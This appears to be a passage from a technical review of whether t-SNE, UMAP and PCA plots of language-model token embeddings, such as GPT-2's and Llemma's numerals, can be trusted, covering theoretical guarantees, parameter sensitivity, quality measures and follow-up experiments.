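They judge a layout by picking two random points from one cluster, drawing a circle centered on the first that passes through the second, and counting the points inside. In a good layout, few points from other clusters fall inside the circle. They prove that in the best SNE layout the average logarithm of this count is at most 200 log(2a), where a is the number of points per cluster. This bound is too loose to be useful for a vocabulary. Even with a = 2 it is 277, while the logarithm of the number of tokens in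 GPT-2's vocabulary is only 10.8, so every possible plot of that vocabulary satisfies it.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase of t-SNE, when the attraction between dots is increased. They assume that any two points in a cluster of m points have similarity pᵢⱼ ≥ 1/(10nm), where n is the total number of points. With suitable settings, the dots of each cluster then contract exponentially fast into a small disc. The discs of different clusters could still overlap, although they consider it extremely unlikely that two would share a centre.

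Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) closed that gap under stricter conditions in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*. They divide all n points into k clusters, each with at least 0.1·n/k points. Each cluster must have a number b such that every point in it is within a squared distance of b from at least 51% of the cluster, and no two of its points have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ). The squared distance between points in different clusters must be at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b values. When γ is small, distances within a cluster are nearly equal, and a small separation between clusters is enough.

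Under these conditions, and with specific settings, early exaggeration separates all the clusters with at least 99% probability. In the proof, random starting positions put the clusters' centres slightly apart, and the centres hardly move because points in different clusters barely attract each other. The clusters shrink until they are much smaller than the gaps between their centres, before the centres can drift together.

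t-SNE can separate clusters that overlap in the full space. A round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions has a radius of about √d, but t-SNE can separate such clouds when their centres are roughly d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 768 dimensions, the radius is about 28 and the required separation about 5. In an example with ten clouds whose centres were half a radius apart, t-SNE separated the clouds and PCA merged them.

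Arora and colleagues also prove that t-SNE can show a group even when it has the same centre as the other points. If half the points come from a tight Gaussian cloud and half from a cloud 1.5 to 10 times as wide, the tight half becomes visible as a group. Unusually short embeddings might form a visible group for this reason, although they make up much less than half of a vocabulary. *EmbedOR* (2025) extends the main guarantee to a modified t-SNE that uses a curvature-based distance, so the extension doesn't apply to standard t-SNE plots.

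### Why vocabularies fail the conditions

Cluster size is one obstacle to applying the guarantee to token embeddings. Arora and colleagues require the number of clusters, k, to be well below n^(1/5), where n is the number of points. For GPT-2's vocabulary, n^(1/5) is 8.7. Even with eight clusters, each would need at least 628 tokens, so the guarantee can't cover clusters as small as the months or the days of the week.

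Spelling variants are another case. If "Run" is half as far from "run" as a typical member of the same cluster, the squared distance is a quarter of the typical one, so γ must be at least 3. Tokens in different clusters would then have to be √(1 + 3 × 10.8), or about 5.8, times as far apart as typical members of one cluster. Gaps that wide are implausible in GPT-2, where a typical token's 1,000th nearest neighbour is at most about 1.4 times as far away as its 10th.

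The condition on pᵢⱼ fails because t-SNE software, at a perplexity of 30, usually sets p(j|i) to zero for all but a token's 90 nearest neighbours. GPT-2's 1,694 numerals form about 1.43 million pairs, of which at most 90 × 1,694, or about 152,000, can have a pᵢⱼ above zero. At least 89% of the pairs therefore violate the condition, however tightly the numerals cluster.

Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found that 48% of the pairs within clusters of handwritten digits had too small a pᵢⱼ, and so did 92% of those in an artificial dataset of two crescents. None of the seven datasets they checked met Arora and colleagues' conditions for any γ between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰.

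Data that fail these conditions can still produce a good plot. t-SNE separates the MNIST digits well, although a sample of them fails the pᵢⱼ condition. But these theorems are no reason to trust a vocabulary plot that shows clear groups.

### Clusters that t-SNE misses

Yang and colleagues also collected five datasets, with 58,000 to 11 million points, in which t-SNE failed to show known clusters. They confirmed that the clusters existed by sorting the table of neighbour probabilities by cluster, which put most of the high values in blocks along the diagonal. They then ran t-SNE for 10,000 steps, ten times the usual number. Three datasets each formed a diamond full of small fragments, one formed a ball and one formed a tangle.

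On the three smallest datasets, they tried perplexities from 10 to 150, other shapes of the t-curve, and two better optimisers. The optimisers mostly reached a lower loss, but the fragments remained. Another method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly, even though its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss than t-SNE's own. In these cases, the worse picture has the lower t-SNE loss, so running t-SNE for longer wouldn't help.

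The researchers judged the plots by eye, but the difference between a few clear groups and many fragments is large. A plot that shows no group, as Mistral's does for toxic tokens, is therefore weak evidence that there is no cluster.

### The same plot from much weaker clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, ask what a plot with clear groups reveals about the data behind it. Their main results come from a simple property of the neighbour probabilities. If the same constant C is added to every squared distance d², then

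exp(−(d² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²).

The extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of p(j|i), so it cancels. Multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change p(j|i) either.

The token with four neighbours at squared distances 1, 1, 4 and 9 shows how much this can hide when C is 100 and 2σ² is 1.

| Distance before | Distance after | Probability before and after |
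| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.05 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 10.05 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 10.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 10.44 | 0.0002 |

Adding the same constant C to every squared distance between tokens does not change how t-SNE treats them. One way to add C is to give each token an extra axis of its own and move it √(C/2) along that axis. In this example, the farthest neighbour was three times as far away as the nearest before the change and is only 4% farther after it.

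Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the dataset's score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when points are about as close to another cluster as to their own.

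They prove that for any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points, and any ε between 0 and 1, another dataset has ε times the silhouette score and the same t-SNE plots at every perplexity. A plot here is any layout where the gradient is zero, so the program could stop there. In the proof, C increases gradually, which makes the distances more equal and moves the score towards 0 while the plots stay the same. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

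The researchers also built such an impostor for real measurements of 2,638 blood cells. Its clusters were much weaker than those in the original data, but the two t-SNE plots were almost indistinguishable.

An impostor keeps the order of all distances, so every token has the same nearest neighbours as before. If the numerals were closer to one another than to other tokens, they still are, but the gap around them may have shrunk to almost nothing. This theorem shows that a plot can't reveal how strong a cluster is, but it doesn't show that t-SNE invents clusters.

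Bergam and colleagues also prove that any two plots t-SNE can produce from n points, however different, can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In both datasets, all points are almost equally far apart. Starting from 200 equidistant points, the researchers obtained strikingly different plots from datasets whose squared distances differed by no more than 1%. They designed these changes to have a large effect, so random noise may change a plot much less. But t-SNE can show well-separated groups even when the distances in the data are all nearly equal.

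The exact theorems use up to n − 1 dimensions, which would be 50,256 for GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768. Something similar still happens in 768 dimensions, because random noise spread evenly over them adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, varying by about 5%. In one experiment, t-SNE plots of two Gaussian clouds hardly changed as the number of dimensions rose from 250 to 4,000, even though the distances became more and more alike. This lets t-SNE find weak clusters under a lot of noise, but it also means that the white space in a plot doesn't show how much noise there is.

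Running PCA first, as Dey and colleagues did for GPT-2 and Llemma, breaks the exact equality, but in tests with 1,000 points from two clouds in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots. UMAP has a comparable weakness. Its formula subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, so adding a constant to every unsquared distance leaves all link weights unchanged. For the blood cells and their impostor, UMAP drew similar groups in different positions.

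### A point in the middle and a point far away

One extra point can hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE drew them as two groups. When they added a single point at the average of the data, the groups disappeared. The same happened with 5,000 points.

In so many dimensions, the points are all about equally far apart, and a point added at their average is only about 0.71 times as far from each of them as they are from one another. The added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most points and takes a disproportionate share of their probability. At a perplexity of 1, it takes all of it. For that case, the researchers prove that the added point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from one with no clusters. At ordinary perplexities, they have only experimental evidence. In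 one experiment on 2,225 BBC news articles covering five topics, adding 220 points in unhelpful places halved the plot's silhouette score.

Vocabularies already contain points like these, such as the barely trained tokens near GPT-J's average embedding and the short embeddings in Qwen 3.8-27B. These tokens could hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to do by removing the tokens and redrawing the plot.

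t-SNE treats a point far from all the others quite differently. Suppose a flat boundary separates one dot from the rest, and divide the width of the empty gap by the diameter of the rest (or by 1 if the diameter is smaller). Bergam and colleagues prove that this ratio can't exceed about 3.27 in a large t-SNE plot, no matter how remote the point is in the data. The other points always attract a remote point to some extent, while the repulsion fades faster with distance. A dot beyond the limit would move back towards the others.

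The bound alone is not very worrying, because a dot three plot-widths away would still be obvious, but in practice the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2. In a sample of financial data with 5,050 points, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent points apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. If some of Llemma's numerals are isolated in the full space, a t-SNE plot is a poor way to find them.

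### What no flat drawing can preserve

Bergam and colleagues also cite a broader result, that any method which draws data in a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved this in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, where "almost all inputs" has a narrower meaning than one might expect.

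The input is a graph linking each pair of neighbouring points. In the simplest version, a drawing preserves the graph if, for some distance r, all linked dots are less than r apart and all unlinked dots are at least r apart. Suppose a token has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another. Their dots must all be less than r from the central dot but at least r from each other, and a plane has room for only five such dots. No method can therefore preserve the graph in a flat drawing if a short embedding is a near neighbour of thousands of unrelated tokens.

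Snoeck and colleagues prove that all but a tiny fraction of the possible graphs on n points need at least n/15 − 1/4 Euclidean dimensions. For a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, that is about 3,350 dimensions. But a typical one of these graphs links half of all pairs of points, which would give each token about 25,000 neighbours.

They also consider graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. For 50,000 tokens with 30 neighbours each, their formula requires only 1.9 dimensions, so it doesn't rule out a plane, but applying the idea behind the proof directly to a plane does. In nearly all such graphs, a chain of at most 12 links connects any two tokens, so all the dots fit into a square with sides of 12r. A 17 × 17 grid divides this square into 289 smaller ones. Any two dots in the same small square are less than r apart, so their tokens must be neighbours. At most 31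 tokens can all be neighbours of one another, so the drawing has room for at most 289 × 31 = 8,959 of the 50,000 tokens.

Still, "almost all" means almost all graphs, not almost all real datasets. Two neighbours of the same token are often neighbours of each other in embeddings, as with "56", "57" and "58", but rarely in a random graph with 30 links per token. Chains, rings and isolated groups of mutual neighbours all fit into very few dimensions. The researchers also studied random graphs with built-in clusters, and the number of dimensions these need still typically grows with log n.

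The theorem is about preserving every neighbour, so it doesn't conflict with the proof that t-SNE can separate whole clusters. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what share of the neighbourhoods a drawing can preserve, which would be more useful to know for a vocabulary.

### Does continuity keep neighbours together?

Robinson and colleagues (2024) argue that GPT-2's numeral region is very probably one connected piece, because t-SNE is continuous and so keeps nearby tokens together. They accept that t-SNE can also place distant tokens side by side, but argue that this is less likely for separate pieces, which repel each other in t-SNE's cost function.

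Continuity doesn't guarantee that tokens with similar embeddings get nearby dots. A continuous function gives nearly the same output for inputs that are close enough, but "close enough" can mean closer than any two tokens are. Any assignment of dots to a finite set of tokens is therefore continuous, including a random shuffle.

A more meaningful test is to move one extra point gradually through the full space, keep the other dots fixed, and see where t-SNE would put it. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) reports this test on 500 points from two overlapping clouds. Near the midpoint between the clouds, a slight movement of the extra point made its dot jump to a different place. These jumps push points from the overlap to the edges of the groups, which makes the groups look more distinct than they are. Other jumps break the plot into small, spurious subgroups,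 though usually less so at higher perplexities.

Nearly identical datasets can have entirely different t-SNE plots, so the map from datasets to plots isn't continuous. Even a line of points in three dimensions came out tangled when Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE with default settings. The random starting positions had put parts of the line across each other, and the program couldn't untangle them.

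The argument about repulsion is better, because two large pieces with no neighbours in common do only repel each other. But tokens outside a piece also pull on it if it has 90 tokens or fewer, as with Llemma's numerals. Ordinary t-SNE also leaves little white space, so two pieces that repel each other can end up side by side and look like one. The numeral region could therefore be a large piece with several small ones attached. Robinson and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the numerals occupy "a small number of connected components".

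Much of the study doesn't depend on this argument.

| Conclusion | Evidence from the full space | Evidence from the t-SNE plot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2's numerals have a lower local dimension than its other tokens | Neighbour counts around each token | None needed |
| GPT-2's tokens don't form a manifold | Changes of slope in the neighbour counts of several tokens | Dimension changes along a line across the plot |
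| Llemma's tokens don't form a manifold | No clear change of slope for the tokens shown | Dimension changes within one visible region |
| GPT-2's numerals form one connected piece | None | They share one visible region |

The case for Llemma is weaker than for GPT-2 because it relies mostly on the plot. Robinson and colleagues calculated each token's local dimension in the full space, but then looked for sudden changes along a line across the plot. If t-SNE places two distant regions next to each other, the dimension can change suddenly at their border even though the regions don't touch in the full space. The statistical test in their 2025 paper avoids this problem because it uses only distances in the full space.

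One can also easily check without a plot whether the numerals are connected. The method is to link any two tokens less than a certain distance apart, measured in all 768 dimensions, and then increase that distance step by step. If the numerals join into one piece before other tokens join them, they are a single, separate group at that scale.

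## Tests of parameters, random starts and reliability

A t-SNE plot depends on the chosen perplexity, learning rate, number of steps and starting positions of the dots. Experiments show that these choices can merge groups, split them or create them from noise, and that the right perplexity depends on the size of the group. Redrawing the plot with a new random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, is a weaker check than it seems, because every run uses the same distances between tokens and can reproduce the same chance grouping.

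### Settings that change a plot

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on small artificial datasets whose true arrangement they knew.

| Data | Perplexity | Plot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate clusters | 5 to 50 | Two groups, with varying shapes |
| Two separate clusters | 100 | The groups merge |
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | 2 | Striking clumps |
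| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | 30 | An almost even spread |
| A tight group inside one 50 times as wide | 30 | A group inside a group |
| A tight group inside one 50 times as wide | 50 | The outer points form a ring |

At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE forms clumps even in random data. Every point has some nearest neighbours by chance, and t-SNE gathers them into small groups because only about two neighbours attract each point strongly. Someone looking for clusters could easily settle on such a plot by tuning the perplexity until groups appeared.

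A perplexity that works for one dataset can fail for a larger one. In a test with three clusters of 50 points each, where one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another, a t-SNE plot with a perplexity of 50 showed the distances between clusters fairly well. When each cluster had 200 points, none of the perplexities tested showed them well.

Wattenberg and colleagues also stopped some runs after 10 to 120 steps. The two clusters then looked like lines or single points, so pinched shapes suggest an unfinished run. They mostly used 5,000 steps and a learning rate of 10, the number multiplied by the gradient to set the size of each step. They didn't test the learning rate separately. In their experience, the most important thing was to continue until the layout stopped changing.

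A learning rate of 10 would be far too low for a vocabulary. The pᵢⱼ sum to 1 over all pairs, so each token's share and the gradient on its dot shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n. At the same learning rate, a dot in a plot of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would move about 335 times less per step than a dot in a plot of 150. Many programs therefore raise the learning rate with the number of points.

The effect of random starting positions depended on the perplexity. For points along a knotted loop, two of five runs at a perplexity of 2 produced a closed circle, and the other three broke the loop in different places. There were too few strong links to pull the broken ends back together. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs looked the same apart from rotation or mirroring.

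### Why a class of 44 tokens is sensitive to perplexity

t-SNE first turns distances into neighbour probabilities and then arranges the dots. The perplexity affects the first stage, and van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, developed a way to check that stage without drawing anything. Precision is the share of a point's neighbour weight that goes to its own class. Recall is the share of the class that the neighbour links reach. The strict version of recall requires a direct link to every other member, while the lenient version is complete as soon as chains of links within the class connect them all.

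They tested the method on three separate clusters of 50 points.

| Perplexity | Precision | Lenient recall | Strict recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | Very low | Very low |
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 149 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a perplexity of 2, each cluster split into many small groups. Lenient recall was already complete at 5, and the plot at 68 still showed three separate clusters. Above 68, links between clusters became increasingly important.

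The perfect precision at a perplexity of 68 is partly a product of the method. Each point has only 49 others in its cluster, which give a perplexity of at most 49, when all are weighted equally. A perplexity of 68 therefore requires at least 8% of the weight to go to other clusters. Precision stays at 1.00 because van der Hoorn and colleagues discard the weakest links, which make up 10% of the total weight.

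The same reasoning applies to numerals. Suppose a token's group has m other members, and the program also gives weight to M tokens outside the group. The smallest share q of the weight that can go outside satisfies

h(q) + (1 − q) log₂ m + q log₂ M = log₂(perplexity),

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). If m is at least as large as the perplexity, q can be zero. The table assumes that the program considers three times as many neighbours as the perplexity.

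| Size of group | Perplexity 5 | Perplexity 30 | Perplexity 50 | Perplexity 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0% | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| 44 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 20% |
| 1,694 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are best cases, in which all members of the group are equally close to the token. If Llemma's 44 numerals formed one compact group, a perplexity of 30 or 50 would do little harm, because the other tokens among each numeral's neighbours would carry hardly any weight. But if the ten ordinary digits are close together and the superscripts aren't, at least 28% of each digit's weight goes to other tokens at a perplexity of 30, and 38% at 50. Those tokens pull the digits towards other parts of the plot. A perplexity of 5 would avoid this, but it could break up the class or produce clumps from noise.

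GPT-2's 1,694 numerals could instead break into pieces at a perplexity of 30, because each has links to at most about 5% of the others. In a test on 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from eight known bundles in a brain, t-SNE split bundles into several groups at the same perplexity, which is the default. A search found the best balance of precision and lenient recall at a perplexity of 606. One bundle's members were not all connected until the perplexity reached 1,331, and at 4,609 several other bundles moved close together. A vocabulary with twelve months and more than a thousand numerals probably has no single best perplexity either.

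This search for a perplexity uses the class labels, so it favours plots in which tokens of that class appear close together. A fair comparison would include the same search for random sets of tokens.

### A case where perplexity made little difference

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, used t-SNE to plot token vectors from models trained on program code. They selected certain kinds of token, such as "def", brackets and variable names, from 100 Python programs. They plotted every layer of every model at perplexities from 5 to 50, with up to 50,000 steps so that each run could settle. Higher perplexities made the groups tighter, but the overall arrangement stayed similar, with tokens of the same type near each other.

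Anand and colleagues compared the plots by eye, so they may have missed smaller changes. They also plotted contextual vectors from inside the models rather than rows of the embedding matrix. A common token such as an opening bracket appears many times in 100 programs and gets a dot for each appearance, whereas it would have only one dot in a plot of the embedding matrix. Its group can therefore be much larger than the perplexity, which may be why the settings mattered so little.

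### Why new seeds can't validate a group

A seed can change where the dots start and, in UMAP, which pairs of dots repel each other at each step. It doesn't change the distances between the token embeddings, so repeating a plot with a new seed can expose a mistake in the layout. In one UMAP plot of the nerve fibres, van der Hoorn and colleagues found one bundle cut in two by another. In a second plot with the same settings, the bundle was whole. Its recall was very high, so the links were there and the split was a mistake in the first layout.

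Repeating a plot is much less useful for guarding against a chance pattern in the data. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) made more than a million plots for *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, some of them to test UMAP's stability on 31 datasets at its default settings. In that test, they made 1,000 plots of each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, 100 of each with up to 2 million, and 10 of each larger one. They aligned each plot with the first one for the same dataset and measured how far the dots' positions still differed.

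The plots were much more stable for some datasets than for others. For a dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible groups and outliers changed from run to run, so two people using identical settings could have counted different numbers of clusters. For points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, which has no groups, the plots hardly changed, and the median of 1,000 aligned plots was almost identical to a single plot. But these plots showed dense and sparse patches that the Gaussian doesn't have.

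The patches are stable because some random points happen to lie closer together than others, and these distances don't change between runs. UMAP links the same neighbours each time and usually calculates its starting positions from those links. t-SNE also calculates its neighbour probabilities before it moves any dots, and with a PCA start a new seed may change almost nothing. Agreement between seeds shows that the program gives consistent results on the same data. The neighbours may still be close only by chance, and the gap around a group may be narrower than it looks, since t-SNE can exaggerate weak clusters in every run.

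Dey and colleagues' remark that their results for GPT-2 and Llemma were similar across runs therefore rules out only an unlucky layout.

Changing the data slightly before each run is a better test. When Nylund and colleagues added 1% or 5% random noise and took the median of many plots, the false patches weakened, and the usual measures of plot quality changed little on average. With more noise, or with plots made from only part of the data, the results preserved close neighbours less well but often kept more of the large-scale arrangement.

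### Trustworthiness and continuity

Two common measures of a plot's quality are trustworthiness, which falls when the plot shows false neighbours, and continuity, which falls when it separates true neighbours.

Trustworthiness is calculated from the k nearest dots to each token's dot in the plot. Each of those neighbours that isn't among the token's k nearest in the full space adds a penalty of r − k, where r is its rank as a neighbour in the full space. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the largest possible penalty. Continuity is calculated the same way, with the plot and the full space swapped.

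Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens and k = 3. For one token, the three nearest dots in the plot are its first, second and seventh nearest neighbours in the full space. Its third nearest neighbour is only the fifth nearest dot.

| Measure | Penalty | Largest possible penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthiness | 7 − 3 = 4 | 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 | 0.73 |
| Continuity | 5 − 3 = 2 | 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 | 0.87 |

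The scores for a whole plot are averages over all tokens.

A high trustworthiness score can be misleading when the vocabulary is large. Suppose that in a plot of GPT-2's tokens, the 30 dots nearest to each token all rank about 1,000th among its neighbours in the original embedding space. The penalty per token is 30 × 970 = 29,100, but the largest possible penalty is about 1.5 million, so trustworthiness is still 0.98. A completely random layout would score about 0.5. The share of each token's 30 nearest neighbours in the embedding space that are also among its 30 nearest in the plot is easier to interpret, and in this example it would be zero.

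De Bodt and colleagues point out that the best achievable score for a dataset is usually unknown, so even a careful measurement may not show whether a plot is good enough. These scores also ignore labels, so a plot can score well on average and still misplace some tokens, including the numerals.

### Changing the data instead of the seed

In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) used both measures to test how plots respond to small changes in the data. They worked with two sets of images, two sets of cells and a set of newsgroup posts, each with 1,440 to 6,188 points. They resampled the points, duplicated some of the most unusual ones, or added noise. For each kind and strength of change, they made ten altered datasets and ran t-SNE and UMAP on each with five seeds.

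t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP on both measures, but it was still sensitive to some changes. Its scores for the newsgroup posts, the only text in the study, dropped comparatively sharply as the samples shrank. In a dataset of worm cells, t-SNE showed clear paths of development, but at a noise strength of 0.02 the paths moved closer together and some collapsed towards the centre. In a dataset of blood cells, duplicating 2% of the points, chosen mainly from the outliers, was enough to mix two classes that had overlapped only partly before.

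PCA had a similar weakness. It initially showed several paths in the worm data, but only one was clearly visible after 1% of the points were duplicated in the same way. Extra copies of extreme points add variance in their direction and can turn the axes that way. PCA gives the same plot every time it runs on the same data, so repeated runs would not have revealed this.

Vocabularies contain rows that could have this effect, such as padding rows and several spellings of one word. But a vocabulary isn't a random sample from a larger population, so resampling tokens doesn't imitate the way embeddings vary. A second training run with new random starting values and a different order of training text would imitate it better. If numerals grouped together in both runs, the group couldn't be due to chance in a single embedding matrix.

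How much a plot changes is also a poor guide to how faithfully it represents the data. Across repeated samples of the same data, distances between dots varied far more with UMAP than with t-SNE, although the two methods had similar average trustworthiness. Hasan and colleagues give no threshold for calling a plot stable, because how much change is acceptable depends on what the plot is for.

Perturbation can also help to judge individual dots. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a method that flags dots whose positions look unreliable. This method would be useful for checking the few numerals that t-SNE places away from the rest.

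### The dispute over exploration

Biologists routinely use t-SNE and UMAP to plot thousands of cells by the activity of their genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes severe distortion, which makes the plots unreliable even for exploration. They also arranged cells in the shape of an elephant, and considered the usual plots about as arbitrary.

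Part of their evidence is a comparison of each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data and in the plot. Chari and Pachter measured the difference with the Jaccard distance,

1 − (neighbours in both sets) / (neighbours in either set),

which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they share nothing. If 10 of the 30 neighbours survive, the sets contain 50 different cells between them and the Jaccard distance is 0.8, which sounds like near-total failure. But in a dataset of 20,000 cells, random placement would preserve only about 0.045 of the 30 neighbours. Keeping 10 is more than 200 times as many as chance. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on whether someone wants to trust each neighbour or look for broad groups.

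Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that Chari and Pachter's measures were too limited. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances, but they found that measures of how well neighbours and cell types stay together do distinguish these plots from the elephant-shaped one. They concluded that the plots can provide biologically relevant information. Herring and Lister (2025), in *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*, dispute the use of nearest neighbours to measure how well a plot keeps the structure of the data.

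Keeping cell types together is good evidence only if the types were defined without similar calculations. Biologists often define cell types by clustering measurements of gene activity, so a plot that keeps the types together may partly repeat another algorithm's result. Numerals don't have this problem, because anyone can recognise one from its spelling without looking at the embedding.

De Bodt and colleagues defend the plots as tools, like microscopes, for finding things nobody thought to look for. Some of them had earlier noticed clusters of retracted papers on a map of scientific abstracts. They also point out that clustering algorithms require subjective choices too but are criticised less. However, they advise against clustering or otherwise analysing the two-dimensional coordinates, and say that a plot shouldn't support a definitive claim without an independent test. The review's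 authors include UMAP's creator, Leland McInnes, and Kobak, who also helped write the reply, so the two defences aren't independent.

The defenders make a convincing case for a limited use of these plots. A plot could reveal a group of numerals worth investigating even if it preserves only a third of each token's neighbours. Chari and Pachter's criticism applies fully when researchers don't investigate beyond the plot.

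### Checking a numeral group

To test whether a group of numerals in a plot of GPT-2's embeddings exists in the full space, a researcher can first decide which tokens count as numerals, including whether "20th" does, and merge variants such as "354" and " 354". The researcher can then find each numeral's 30 nearest neighbours using all 768 dimensions and count how many are numerals. The published token counts, which don't merge variants, give baselines for comparison.

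| | GPT-2 | Llemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numeric tokens | 1,694 | 44 |
| Share of the vocabulary | 3.4% | 0.14% |
| Numerals expected among 30 random neighbours | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Total expected for the whole class | 1,712 of 50,820 | 1.8 of 1,320 |

Testing whether numerals form a cluster requires both the average number of other numerals among a numeral's 30 nearest neighbours and the ratio of that number to chance. If the average were 25 in GPT-2, it would be 25 times the chance level and strong evidence of a cluster. In Llemma, an average of just one would also be about 25 times the chance level, but the other 29 neighbours would not be numerals, so the numerals would be closer together than chance predicts without forming a cluster.

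Shuffling the labels shows how much the totals vary by chance. Each shuffle keeps every token's neighbour list but labels 44 random tokens "numeral", and the count is then repeated. If the real total is higher than the totals from all 999 shuffles, the chance of such a result with random labels is about 1 in 1,000. This is safer than a formula that treats every neighbour as an independent draw, because a single numeral with an unusually short embedding could appear on the lists of all 43 others and add 43 to a total that would be about 1.8 by chance. The test is therefore worth repeating without the numeral that appears on the most lists, to see whether the total is still unusually high.

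As with toxic words, the random sets should resemble the class in length and frequency. Most of Llemma's numerals are single characters, so the best comparison is with other single characters that are about as common. If letters and punctuation marks are as close to one another as the numerals are, the numerals cluster more because they are single characters than because they are numbers.

A second method is most useful if it makes different errors. UMAP is weak confirmation of a t-SNE plot because both methods start from nearest neighbours, so the same short embeddings can distort both. K-means on the full embeddings, or a PCA plot, depends on the embeddings in a different way. If the numerals spread over many k-means groups, they may still be close together, since k-means can split a continuous cloud. If nearly all the numerals fall into one or two groups that contain few other tokens,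 this supports the neighbour count.

Finally, researchers should redraw the plot at several perplexities, such as 5, 30, 50 and 100, and publish every version. GPT-2 has enough numerals for them to stay together at the higher values, though they may split at 5. Llemma's numerals could form a visible group at 30 that fades at 100 even if the group is real, because at 100 at least 20% of their weight has to go to tokens outside the group. If a group appears at only one setting and its neighbour count is no higher than for shuffled labels, it is probably an artefact. If the count is high but the numerals look scattered at every setting, the group is real and the plots don't show it.

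## Experiments on whether the groups affect the model

A group of nearby token embeddings could be real and still not affect what the model does. To find out, researchers have to run the model on specially chosen prompts, or change its embeddings and measure the effect on its output. Changing the embeddings has shown that models use some of the information in them. But models can also learn language from fixed embeddings that aren't arranged by meaning. None of these experiments starts from a group found in a plot and tests whether the model uses it as a unit.

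### Prompts made from one class of token

For their 2025 poster, Dey and colleagues gave Llemma 7B prompts made only of capitalised tokens and Pythia 6.9B prompts made only of numerals. Both models produced many tokens from outside the prompt's class, but fewer when the prompts were longer.

One would expect this even if the groups in the plots had no influence on the model. In ordinary text, lower-case words usually follow a few capitalised ones, while a long run of capitalised words suggests a heading or list that will continue. A model trained to predict text learns both patterns regardless of how its embeddings are arranged. A useful control would be a class of equally common tokens that don't form a group. If the models left that class just as often, the grouping would not explain the behaviour.

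Dey and colleagues also prompted Mistral 7B with random strings of tokens. The output had a high chance of containing toxic tokens, although the prompts contained none, and other models showed similar trends. The researchers conclude that toxic tokens have "high reachability within the embedding space", but the poster's text gives no rates for random strings or ordinary prompts. Longer outputs are also more likely to contain a toxic token. If one in every 1,000 tokens of ordinary output were toxic, 39% of 500-token responses would contain at least one. Random strings also look like spam or corrupted web pages, so a model may continue with similar text. Mistral also scores possible next tokens with a separate output matrix, so the positions of toxic tokens in its input matrix don't determine how easily they appear.

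Dey and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 and Llemma on more than 160,000 mathematical questions. Llemma answered five times as many correctly, and they took this as support for the idea that GPT-2's tight group of numerals makes it bad at mathematics. But the two models differ in many other ways, such as size and training. A more direct test would be to move GPT-2's numeral embeddings apart and ask the same questions again, although the model would need some retraining.

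*Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts* (2025), from the same group, describes a more systematic experiment. The researchers prompted Llemma with each of its 32,016 tokens, preceded only by the marker that starts a text. In one version, they recorded the three highest probabilities at each of 30 positions in the response. They used these 90 numbers as each token's coordinates in a new space. The local dimension around tokens in this space was similar to the large-radius dimension in the original embeddings, with a median of about 10. Tokens that were isolated in the embedding matrix also tended to get lower values in the new space.

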